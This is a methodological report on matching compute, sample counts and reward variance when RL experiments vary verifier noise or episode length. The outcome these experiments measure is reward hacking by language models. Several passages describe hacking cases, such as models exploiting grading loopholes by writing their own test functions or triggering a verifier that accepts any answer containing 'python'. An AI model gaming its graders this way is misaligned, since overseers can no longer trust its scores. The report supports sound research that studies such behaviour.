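# Matching compute, sample counts and reward variance when verifiability or episode length is varied in reinforcement learning experiments

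## What else changes when verifiability or episode length is varied

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at tasks and changing its weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Safety researchers use it to train copies of one model under different conditions and see which conditions produce unwanted behaviour, especially reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Two of the conditions they vary are verifiability, which is how reliably the reward tells a good response from a bad one, and episode length, which is the number of turns or tokens (word fragments) in one complete attempt. A property that an experimenter varies on purpose is called a factor, and each value it takes is called a level.

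If an experimenter trains one copy of a model on a clean reward and another on a reward with random errors, and stops both after 200 rounds, she might find hacking in 60% of the first copy's attempts and 20% of the second's. Two explanations would fit these results equally well. The noise may have discouraged hacking, or the second copy may have learned less of everything by round 200, including hacking, and would have reached 60% by round 500.

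The second story is realistic. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems with a loophole in the grading, such as a test function that the model could write for itself. For each run they noted the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. With the same starting model, that step changed when they varied the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem or the order of the problems, and it also differed between repeats of an identical recipe. Four problem orders that they chose using a simulator delayed it by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orders. None of these changes altered the reward. The models were small (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and there were only two loopholes, so the size of the shifts may not carry over to other settings. But because such shifts can occur, a comparison at a fixed step is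 suspect.

Noise can produce the same kind of lag in ordinary task performance. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a run "delayed" if its true performance stays below a clean run's for most of training and then ends up close to it. Moderate random errors had this effect in their arithmetic experiments. Comparing the two runs halfway through training would show a difference that largely disappears by the end.

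### The training loop

*Lecture 4* of Lambert's course on training language models after pretraining describes the loop that nearly all of these experiments share. The training program draws a set of prompts, and the model writes one or more complete responses to each. Each response, from the prompt to the final reward, is a rollout or episode. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, gives every rollout a reward. The training program converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout's reward is than a baseline. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that makes high-advantage rollouts more likely and low-advantage ones less likely, averages it over a batch of rollouts, and moves the weights a small distance in that direction. This change is an update, and the learning rate scales its size. The updated model writes the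 next rollouts.

Most recipes can also include a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the one training began from. The penalty's strength is called beta. For PPO, an older algorithm with the same loop, Lambert gives typical values of 256 to 1,024 prompts per batch, a learning rate of 1e-6 to 5e-6, and a beta of 0.01 to 0.1.

Many current experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of rollouts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

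A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. Take four rollouts of which one is correct, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1, so the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. If it rejects the right answer instead, all four rewards and advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the group, apart from any effect of the KL penalty. The run still generates four rollouts and counts an update, so a verifier error can change how much the model learns without changing any budget entry in the training log.

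### Two ways to make a reward less verifiable

The cleaner method is to start from a trustworthy verifier and corrupt a known share of its verdicts. Two rates describe the corruption: the false-positive rate, the share of bad responses that earn a reward, and the false-negative rate, the share of good responses that earn none. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, combine them in Youden's index, J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate), which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for an uninformative one. If errors depend only on whether the response is truly correct, the expected reward equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and J is left as a multiplier on the learning signal. (Dividing by σ adds a further factor.)

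*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works this way. It randomly flips the true outcomes of unit tests on code, uses uncorrupted GRPO as the baseline, and sets beta to zero so that only the reward drives the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, for a J of 0.7, and keeps sampling and KL settings identical across conditions. Identical settings are a sensible start, but by the argument above they equalize only the inputs to training, and the amount learned can still differ.

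Even when verifiability is varied by flipping rewards, the error rate does not fully describe a level, because the pattern of errors may also matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems with three unit tests each and corrupted 10% of outcomes in several patterns. The final score was 0.884 with clean rewards, 0.883 when they inverted all the results for a whole group of rollouts at once, and 0.852 when they flipped individual test results independently. The gap between the two patterns is uncertain, since there were six runs with group inversion and only two with independent flips, but there is a reason to expect one. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, and because this happens one time in ten, the expected advantages are 0.8 of the clean ones and keep the same proportions.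 Independent flips change how the rollouts rank within the group.

The other method is to use a weaker verifier. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in single runs, against 0.900 for clean rewards. They warn that changing the judge alters the structure of the errors as well as their rate. This seriously complicates studies of reward hacking, because a real judge's mistakes often follow a pattern that the model being trained can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues built an extreme case, a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, from 85.6% under the clean verifier.

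A swapped verifier may thus both slow learning and open a new loophole. Its error rates also change during training as the model learns to trigger or avoid particular mistakes, whereas the rates of random flips stay as the experimenter set them. A J measured before training therefore describes the swapped verifier's level of verifiability only at the start of training.

### Longer tasks, higher limits and longer credit

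How experimenters lengthen episodes affects what else changes. One way is to lengthen the task. *R-Horizon* (2025) links existing short problems so that later ones depend on earlier ones. *h1* (2025) analyses training at a chosen number of steps with a single reward at the end, which the model earns only if every step is right. Difficulty then rises with length. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, completes a 4-step task 66% of the time and a 16-step task 19% of the time. As *h1* points out, on long enough tasks so few rollouts earn a reward that the learning signal nearly vanishes.

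A second way to vary episode length is to keep the same tasks and raise the limit on turns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the number of steps a model may take in text games, and the number of tool calls and the response length it may use in software repair. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compares GRPO runs at fixed limits and finds that a limit of 50 turns helped on one benchmark and destabilized training on another. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) raises the limit in stages within a run, because preliminary runs that began with many turns tended to collapse. Under that schedule, the turn limit is confounded with training time.

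A step limit only caps episode length, and the actual length also depends on the task and the model. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web-browsing agents on a benchmark where most tasks need about six steps, so a higher limit affects only episodes that would otherwise hit the lower one. In their larger experiments, agents with a limit of 10 took progressively fewer steps during training, while agents with a limit of 30 began to explore at length and without aim. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, and notes that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. Because measured length is partly a result of training, an experimenter who treats it purely as a setting will misread the data.

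A third manipulation leaves episodes unchanged and varies how far back from a reward credit is assigned. This report calls that distance the "horizon". PPO controls it with a discount rate γ and a smoothing parameter λ. A second network predicts future reward at every token, and a token's advantage is the sum of the prediction errors from that token onward, with an error l tokens ahead weighted by (γλ)^l. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, an error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of about 0.006. The prediction network can still carry credit further back as it learns, so λ mostly controls how much the method relies on that network. Lowering γ changes the training objective itself, because it makes distant rewards count for less.

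GRPO in its usual form has no such setting. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so doubling the episode length also doubles the horizon for credit assignment. Some newer methods separate the two. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), for example, scores the model's choices against a distribution computed with hindsight to get a less noisy signal on long tasks. An experiment that reports an effect of "long horizons" under plain GRPO has varied length and credit assignment together, so it cannot show which one caused the effect.

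### Why the budgets cannot all agree

Two identities govern the bookkeeping:

tokens = episodes × mean episode length

updates = episodes ÷ batch size

Batch size here counts episodes, so 256 prompts with 8 rollouts each make a batch of 2,048. Lambert notes that PPO and GRPO may make several passes over the same rollouts, which multiplies the number of updates by the number of passes.

If two levels differ in mean episode length, the first identity implies that they cannot have the same number of both episodes and tokens. This would be the case if short episodes averaged 2,000 tokens and long ones 8,000.

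| Run | Episodes | Tokens | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | 25,600 | 51.2 million | 256 | 100 |
| Long, equal episodes | 25,600 | 204.8 million | 256 | 100 |
| Long, equal tokens, same batch size | 6,400 | 51.2 million | 256 | 25 |
| Long, equal tokens and updates | 6,400 | 51.2 million | 64 | 100 |

In the last row, a smaller batch restores the update count, but each update then averages over a quarter as many episodes, so its gradient is noisier. Changing episode length always changes something else as well, whereas flipping rewards does not by itself alter any of these counts. They may still diverge later if the model trained on flipped rewards starts writing longer or shorter responses.

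*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) shows how matching one quantity can leave others unequal. In this supervised study, models imitated correct actions in workflows of 4, 8 or 16 operations. The two smaller models were trained on 800 actions at every length, which came to 200 workflows at the shortest length and only 50 at the longest. A larger model was trained on 200 workflows for 100 updates at every length, but it processed 409,788 tokens in the run on the shortest workflows and 5,207,038 in the run on the longest. That is nearly thirteen times as many, partly because each update used 64 actions in the longest-workflow run and 8 in the shortest. The paper notes that equal update counts do not match exposure.

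Shen and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns, using the same hyperparameters "for fair comparison" and learning only from successful episodes. The 5-turn agent improved quickly and then got worse, while the 20-turn agent learned slowly, which they attributed to noisier credit assignment. They add in a footnote that the short limit gave fewer successes and shorter episodes, and hence "significantly less training data". The 5-turn agent may have got worse because its episodes were short, or because it trained repeatedly on too little data, which could harm an agent at any episode length.

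### The large-batch gap

Research on image classification had a similar confusion some years earlier, which *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) largely resolved. Classifiers learn from batches of labelled pictures, with one update per batch. Large batches make better use of parallel hardware, but researchers had long observed that models trained with them did worse on new pictures. Keskar and colleagues found that this "generalization gap" persisted even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. They suggested that batch size itself was responsible for the gap, because the noisier gradients of small batches move a model out of "sharp" solutions, where a slight change in the weights greatly increases the loss, and into flatter ones that generalize better.

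Hoffer and colleagues examined what else changed with batch size. In their initial comparison, they trained with every batch size for the same number of epochs, or passes through the data. A run with a batch size of 4,096 therefore saw as many samples as one with a batch size of 128 but made 1/32 as many updates. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, along broadly similar curves for all batch sizes, and that the large-batch runs had stopped much earlier on the curve.

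They then made three cumulative corrections to large-batch training. They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, about 5.7 for a ratio of 32, which keeps the variance of each weight change the same. They adjusted batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network using statistics of the current batch, to compute those statistics on sub-batches of 128. Finally, they stretched the schedule to 32 times as many epochs to make the number of updates equal. A 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, reached 92.83% accuracy with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. The corrections raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, then 90.50%, then 93.07%. Five of the six networks in those experiments finished above their small-batch accuracy, and the sixth was 0.13 points short.

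Hoffer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from the small number of updates rather than from batch size, but their own figures are a little less clear. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate accounts for 3.2 of the roughly 7 points recovered, and the extra updates for about 2.6. The extra updates were added last, so the figures don't show what they would have done on their own. The original comparison seems to have varied at least two things besides batch size.

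Keskar trained until the loss stopped improving, but this precaution did not help. Hoffer and colleagues offer an explanation based on their own models, which kept improving at the initial high learning rate even during long stretches when the validation error looked flat. The benefit appeared only after they lowered the rate, so a flat curve is weak evidence that more training would not help.

Matching the number of updates took 32 times as many passes through the images, so large batches would still have done worse with a fixed budget of samples. Image classifiers can be trained on the same stored images again, but extra updates in reinforcement learning usually require the model to generate new rollouts.

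## Choosing the comparison before choosing what to match

Whether large batches harm an image classifier depends on whether the runs being compared use equal numbers of samples or equal numbers of updates, and each comparison suits a different question. An experimenter who varies verifiability or episode length faces the same choice and must make it before deciding which quantities to match.

### Three comparisons

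A factor can reach behaviour by two routes:

factor → speed and length of learning → behaviour

factor → what the reward favours → behaviour

Random errors in a reward slow learning, so a model may not yet have learned to hack when training stops. The training recipe (learning rate, batch size, number of updates and other settings) also affects how much the model has learned by then, which gives the experimenter some control over this effect. Errors may also change which behaviours earn more reward, and that could matter however long training lasts.

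In a same-recipe comparison, the experimenter changes only the factor, such as verifiability or episode length, and keeps every other setting the same. This measures the factor's total effect under one set of hyperparameters, including any effect it has by changing compute, sample counts or reward variance. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* mostly makes this kind of comparison.

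In a same-training comparison, the researcher adjusts the training recipe so that the model learns the same amount at every level of the factor being varied, perhaps by giving the noisy level more updates or a higher learning rate. If the adjustment works, slower or longer learning cannot explain any difference that remains.

In a best-recipe comparison, the experimenter searches for good settings separately at each level of the factor, with the same number of trial runs for each search. This measures the factor's effect when training is done competently at every level.

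In the invented experiment described earlier, a clean copy hacks in 60% of attempts after 200 updates and a noisy copy in 20%. Suppose the experimenter had predicted from the error rates that noisy learning would take two and a half times as long, and the noisy copy reaches 60% after 500 updates. Suppose also that tuning each copy separately brings the clean one to 65% and the noisy one to 45% after 200 updates.

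| Comparison | Equal at both levels | Clean | Noisy | Apparent effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe | All settings, 200 updates | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Same training | Predicted amount of learning (200 and 500 updates) | 60% | 60% | None |
| Best recipe | Number of tuning runs, 200 updates | 65% | 45% | −20 points |

All three rows could be true of the same model and noise. If a paper reports only one of them as "the effect of noise", readers have to guess which question it addresses.

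Even a "same recipe" comparison has to specify the unit in which schedules are held fixed. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that a schedule written in steps changes when measured in tokens. If the learning rate warms up over 30 updates and episodes become four times as long, the warm-up still lasts 30 updates but covers four times as many tokens.

### When slower learning is part of the effect

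A developer who is about to train on hard-to-verify tasks with a fixed budget wants to know the total effect of verifiability. If noisy grading means that the model hacks less by the time the money runs out, the reason hardly matters to the developer. A researcher testing whether verifiability shapes a model's values wants to know whether training on easily checked tasks makes a model more inclined to game its graders. She needs to separate that effect from slower learning, because a model that hacks less merely because it has learned less of everything is little evidence of that.

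Statisticians drew this distinction long ago. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. To decide whether the drug benefits a population with its present aspirin habits, a doctor needs the total effect. To decide whether to encourage aspirin during treatment, she needs the effect of the drug at a fixed dose of aspirin, with and without it. Aspirin here is a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Pearl calls the effect with the mediator fixed the controlled direct effect:

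CDE(z) = E[Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)]

Here x and x* are two levels of the treatment, z is the value the experimenter fixes the mediator at, Y is the outcome and E is the average over the population. In a reward experiment, x and x* might be noisy and clean grading, z the amount of learning and Y the hacking rate.

An obvious objection to the same-training comparison is that it removes part of what the experimenter set out to measure. Noise slows learning. If she gives the noisy copy extra updates until it catches up and then reports that noise has little effect, she has left out the slowdown.

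The objection is right about what the comparison omits, and it is decisive for the developer with a fixed budget. It is weaker when the size of the slowdown depends on arbitrary details of the experiment. Pearl discusses a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women in a study were to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a more stable biological fact that carries over to other populations. Learning speed similarly depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates, which another laboratory will set differently. A total effect measured at 200 updates may be a poor guide to the effect in a laboratory that trains for 5,000.

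The experimenter can ask whether the slowdown will persist in the setting where she means to apply the result. It will persist for a developer with a hard limit on compute, but a developer who trains until the score stops rising will remove most of it.

Pearl notes that in nonlinear systems the controlled direct effect depends on the value at which the mediator is fixed, so that value should represent the policy under study. In the invented experiment, neither copy may hack after 20 updates and both may hack constantly after 5,000, so a difference could appear only in between. Measuring at two or three amounts of training is therefore safer than measuring at one. The experimenter also cannot subtract the direct effect from the total effect and attribute the remainder to slower learning, because the remainder includes any interaction between the direct effect and the amount of learning, such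 as noise that alters behaviour only late in training.

"Amount of training" can also refer to several quantities. The 500 noisy updates include 2.5 times as many attempts as the 200 clean ones, and so more chances to find a loophole. Raising the learning rate avoids the extra attempts but enlarges the random part of each weight change. A same-training comparison blocks the upper route only for the quantity it matches.

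Sometimes an experimenter leaves a quantity unequal on purpose. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them by imitation. On a set of counting problems of mixed difficulty, both methods had the same 100 prompts and 19,200 sampled answers. GRPO then made 300 updates on 23.0 million tokens, and the imitation method made 1,992 updates on 15.9 million. Chaudhry did not equalize updates or tokens, because learning from failed answers as well as successful ones is part of what distinguishes GRPO. GRPO scored 9.2 points higher on test problems. The imitation method is unlikely to have trailed for lack of updates, since it made far more of them, but GRPO's higher token count leaves some room for doubt. On the easy problems, GRPO processed about a quarter as many tokens as the imitation method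 and still led by 8.4 points.

### Quantities to set and quantities to observe

Before the first rollout, an experimenter can set how many updates, tokens or arithmetic operations training will use. Final reward, response length, the number of successful episodes and the distance between the trained model and its starting point result from training, so she can match them only afterwards, by picking out runs or checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) where they happen to agree.

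The controlled direct effect requires a mediator that the experimenter can set. According to Pearl, an experiment can estimate this effect when the experimenter randomizes both the treatment and the mediator. Training each level of the factor for 100, 200 and 400 updates does essentially this, but selecting checkpoints with equal reward does not, because the factor helped determine which checkpoints qualify.

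Fixing one budget can make another depend on how training goes. If a run stops after 50 million tokens, for example, the number of updates depends on how much longer the model's responses become during training. *FSPO* (2026), a study of methods for controlling GRPO training, declares the same ceilings for every method (12.583 million training tokens, 1,536 updates and 9.60 GPU-hours per seed, meaning per repeat with its own random starting state) and reports what each seed actually used. Readers can compare the two to see where a run hit one limit before the others.

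Runs compared after the same number of updates should also be at the same point in their training schedules. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, and found that their rankings could flip as the learning rate decayed towards the end of training. They advise comparing runs at the end of their planned budgets. If the learning rate falls over time, an experimenter who wants results at 200 and 500 updates needs a separate run for each length, because the learning rate is still high partway through the longer run.

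### Why equal reward can mislead

Matching two copies on final reward can give a misleading comparison of how much they hack, even though equal scores suggest that they have learned equally much. Suppose noise slows honest problem-solving but doesn't affect how quickly the copies take up hacking. The same uncorrupted grader scores both copies and accepts hacks that exploit the loophole, so reward is the share of honest solutions plus the share of hacks.

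| Update | Clean: honest | Clean: hacks | Clean: reward | Noisy: honest | Noisy: hacks | Noisy: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 200 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 25% | 20% | 45% |
| 300 | 45% | 30% | 75% | 30% | 30% | 60% |

The clean and noisy copies have equal hacking rates at every update. The experimenter then compares checkpoints with a reward of 60%. The clean copy reaches that reward at update 200, when 20% of its attempts are hacks, and the noisy copy reaches it at update 300, when 30% are. She concludes that noise raises the hacking rate by 10 percentage points, but the difference comes from the 100 extra updates. Matching on reward guaranteed this difference, because the noisy copy had fewer honest solutions and could reach 60% only by hacking more.

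Selecting runs by their reward at a fixed update can be even more misleading. Suppose she trains four copies at each noise level, and by luck two at each level find the loophole. After 200 updates, the clean runs have a reward of 60% without the loophole and 80% with it, while the noisy runs have 40% without it and 60% with it. Across all eight runs, noise makes no difference to hacking, since half the runs hack at either level. But if she keeps only the runs with a reward of 60%, she has two clean runs that don't hack and two noisy runs that do.

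Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) illustrates the problem with a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. If a researcher compares only students who have little interest in politics after the class, the two groups contain different kinds of student. Those who took the class and remained uninterested are the hardest to interest, whereas the uninterested students in the control group include many who would have become interested if they had taken it. Randomization made the original groups comparable, but this selection makes them differ, including in ways nobody measured. In the example with eight runs, the unmeasured difference is luck in finding the loophole.

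The distortion can be large in real data. Montgomery and colleagues showed about 1,200 people a short biography of a judge, and for a random half it mentioned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The mention lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale, but it appeared to raise support by 0.257 points among respondents who placed her politically close to themselves. The second estimate was biased because the mention also made her look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. Montgomery and colleagues show that such a bias can be of any size and in either direction. They also found that 46.7% of 75 experimental articles in leading political science journals had conditioned on a post-treatment variable in some way.

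Controlling for final reward in a regression has the same defect as selecting on it. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, warn against the common practice of controlling for a variable on the causal path to see whether the effect disappears. Finding no significant difference in reward between the levels does not make the adjustment safe either, according to Montgomery and colleagues, because failing to detect an effect does not establish that there is none.

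Discarding failed runs is another, easily overlooked form of selection. If noisy runs collapse more often, the remaining runs may be unusual. Montgomery and colleagues mention extreme value bounds as one remedy for missing outcomes. If two noisy runs in ten crash and the other eight hack in 30% of attempts on average, the average for all ten lies between 24% and 44%, depending on how often the crashed runs would have hacked. Chaudhry applied the same reasoning to answers cut off by the length limit. Even with every truncated answer counted as correct for the imitation method and wrong for GRPO, GRPO led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the test problems.

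Experimenters can safely select on characteristics they measure before training. Chaudhry sorted problems into easy, medium and hard by the untrained model's success in eight attempts, so a comparison within the hard problems uses the same problems for every run. In research on people, questions asked before the treatment may change how people respond to it. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) weigh this risk against post-treatment bias in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Sampling from a language model leaves its weights unchanged, so an experimenter can measure as much as she likes before training.

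### When an equal-reward comparison is still useful

Some developers train a model until it reaches a target score, such as 60%, and then stop. With noisy grading they would train for longer and get a model that hacks more, so for them the 10-point difference in the table is a real consequence of the noise. The experimenter can report it as the total effect of noisy grading under that stopping rule, provided she fixed the target beforehand and accounts for runs that never reach it. She still could not claim that noise raises hacking when the amount of training is held constant.

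Comparing models with equal scores can also be useful for describing how else they differ. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained the same model separately with GRPO and with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The two methods reached 74.5% and 75.1% on an arithmetic puzzle, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far. After the model was trained on four tasks in sequence, its accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and risen by 0.8 points with GRPO. These results show that models with nearly identical task scores can differ greatly in other respects, which matters to anyone who chooses models by score. They are also evidence against using distance from the starting model as a universal measure of how much training has taken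 place.

A description is more informative when it covers more than one score. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) plots the trade-off between learning a new task and losing general language ability for about 90 configurations of each of two models, instead of comparing the methods at one matched point. Similarly, a reward experiment could plot reward hacking against honest performance for every checkpoint.

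Whatever the purpose of the comparison, the same grader has to score every level. If the training grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, a model that solves 60% of its tasks gets an average training reward of 52%. Two runs with equal training rewards but different grader error rates are therefore not equally good at the task.

### Equal tuning budgets

A same-recipe comparison can favour one level by accident, since the chosen learning rate may suit clean rewards better than noisy ones. Studies of training methods show how large this effect can be. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) re-examined LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of a model's full weights, and nine proposed improvements to it. After they tuned the learning rate for each method, all ten reached peak performance within 1–2% of one another, although the best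 learning rates of some differed about tenfold. Of 64 earlier papers they checked, 46 had reported results at a fixed learning rate. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the standard optimizer's learning rate in a widely used recipe could by itself double its speed, which equals the largest speedup claimed for newer optimizers. These studies compared methods on an unchanged task, so they show that identical settings don't guarantee a fair test, but not that noise or episode length shifts the best learning rate by as much.

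*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says every method should get a "comparable opportunity to perform well" and asks authors to report the search space, the number of validation trials and the metric used to select the final settings. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) goes further. It treats the tuning protocol as part of the method and says two results are comparable only if both were tuned to the same criterion.

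In experiments on reward hacking, the criterion for selecting settings can bias the result. If the experimenter selects by training reward and a loophole inflates that reward, the search will favour settings that lead to hacking. Selecting with an uncorrupted grader avoids this, but a developer working on hard-to-verify tasks would not have one, so the noisy level gets better tuning than it could in practice. The training reward is suitable for studying what such a developer would end up with, while the uncorrupted grader is suitable for studying the effect of noise under good settings. Selecting on the hacking rate would predetermine the result the experiment is meant to measure.

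Searching the same grid at every level can still miss the best value if it lies outside the grid. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, one method's best learning rate on one model was the largest in the grid at all three adapter sizes. A follow-up added two higher rates, and the best rate rose at two of the sizes. The paper reports the extension separately because it came after the original test results. An experimenter can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand to extend the grid for every level if the best value at any level lies at the edge.

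A full search over nine settings at each of four levels takes 36 runs before the main experiment starts. One way to reduce this is to carry settings over by a published scaling rule, which *Survey of Optimizers* calls transfer tuning. Another is to tune only one side. Chaudhry gave the imitation method 27 tuning runs and ran GRPO on one recipe from earlier work, so that poor tuning of the imitation method could not explain any advantage for GRPO. But one-sided tuning rules out this kind of explanation only if the untuned side wins. If the imitation method had won, its extra tuning would have been an obvious explanation.

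### A decision procedure

Four choices define the comparison, and the experimenter can make all of them before any training.

1. State the question, including whose training the answer should describe and when that training stops. "Does noisy grading reduce hacking?" is too vague. "Does a developer with 200 updates to spend get less hacking if 20% of verdicts are wrong?" calls for a same-recipe comparison, or for a best-recipe one if the developer would retune. "Does noisy grading change hacking in models that have had the same amount of training?" calls for a same-training comparison.

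2. Name the primary budget, the quantity that will be equal at every level. It must be something she can set. For the developer it is whatever the developer pays for, usually compute or tokens. For the question about equal training it may be updates, adjusted by a rule that she fixes beforehand for how much each update teaches.

3. Name one secondary budget and plan a smaller set of runs that match on it. The best candidate is the one most likely to overturn the result. If long and short episodes get equal tokens in the main runs, the long level makes fewer updates at the same batch size, so equal updates is the natural check. A conclusion that survives both does not hang on the choice between them. With five or six budgets, she would have too many chances to find one that gives the result she hoped for.

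4. Fix the tuning rule. She may copy the settings, rescale them by a stated formula, or search. A search needs a range, a number of trials, a selection metric and a rule for optima at the edge of the range.

She should then register the four choices, with a date, where she cannot change them unnoticed. Chaudhry registered three comparisons before training, with a prediction and a success criterion for each. To meet the criterion, a difference had to exceed twice the standard deviation between seeds on the main test and have the same sign on a harder one. One prediction failed, because restricting the imitation method to the most informative prompts did not close the gap with GRPO. Chaudhry reports the failure and labels the comparisons added after the test results as secondary or post hoc. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a first sweep with three seeds suggested that the paper's own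 method was the least sensitive to its hyperparameters. The paper dropped this claim after a registered test with ten seeds per setting did not support it.

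## How noisier rewards slow learning at the same learning rate

In the invented experiment, the researcher predicted from the error rates alone that her noisy copy would need two and a half times as many updates as the clean one. Judging whether such a prediction is possible requires tracing random errors from the rewards to the advantages and then through the optimizer to the weights, because the size of the slowdown can change at each stage.

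### From error rates to a weaker signal

Suppose a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, with a false-positive rate a that is the same for every bad response and a false-negative rate b that is the same for every good one. A response is good if the uncorrupted grader would accept it. In an experiment with a loophole, this includes successful hacks, so random errors slow the learning of hacks as well as honest solutions.

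The average reward is then 1 − *b* for a good response and *a* for a bad one, so the gap shrinks from 1 to Youden's index, *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the errors change that too. If the model gets a share p of its attempts right, the mean reward is q = a + Jp, and the standard deviation of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage of good responses therefore exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. Under a clean verifier the difference is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so noise multiplies it by

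c = J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks by exactly this factor and keeps its direction.

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, then J = 0.7. At a success rate of 50%, the mean reward is 0.45 and σ is 0.497, almost the same as the clean value of 0.5, so the signal falls to 0.70 of its clean value, which is the effect of J alone. At 90%, clean rewards rarely vary, and their σ is only 0.30. The errors raise σ to 0.44, and dividing by this larger σ removes about another third of the signal, leaving 0.47 of its clean value. The same verifier therefore slows learning more once the model is good at the task.

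These figures assume each group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the true values. In practice, groups often have about eight rollouts, and the resulting estimation error matters when success is very common or very rare.

| Success rate | Signal relative to clean, large groups | Signal relative to clean, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
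| 90% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.56 |

At 90% success, 43% of clean groups of eight contain only correct answers and so provide no learning signal. With noise, only 8% of groups have identical rewards. Because the clean run loses more groups this way, the gap between the two levels narrows, at least until the optimizer acts on the gradient.

This calculation may help explain why inverting the rewards of whole groups did less harm than flipping rewards independently at the same 10% rate in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Group inversion leaves 0.8 of the clean signal at every success rate. Independent flips of a binary reward also leave 0.8 at 50% success, but only 0.62 at 90%, and the models in those experiments finished with scores well above 80%.

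### Why the gradient norm does not reveal the loss

An experimenter might hope to notice a weaker signal in the gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient, which most training programs log. But normalization gives the advantages in a large group a variance of 1 whether the verifier is clean or noisy. Noise changes where that variance comes from. El Mansouri and colleagues' proof uses an identity that splits the variance of the noisy rewards into three parts:

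σ² = J²p(1 − p) + p·b(1 − b) + (1 − p)·a(1 − a)

The first part comes from real differences between good and bad responses, and the other two come from verifier errors. In the example, real differences account for 49% of the variance at a success rate of 50% and for 22% at a success rate of 90%, compared with 100% for clean rewards. (These shares are the squares of 0.70 and 0.47.)

The gradient norm mostly reflects the combined size of the gradient's useful part and its noise. Even with a perfect verifier, a batch gradient is very noisy because it depends on which responses the model happened to sample. If the useful part has length 1 and the noise, at right angles to it, has length 10, the norm is √101, or about 10.05. Cutting the useful part to 0.7 lowers the norm to about 10.02, a change too small to notice in a log.

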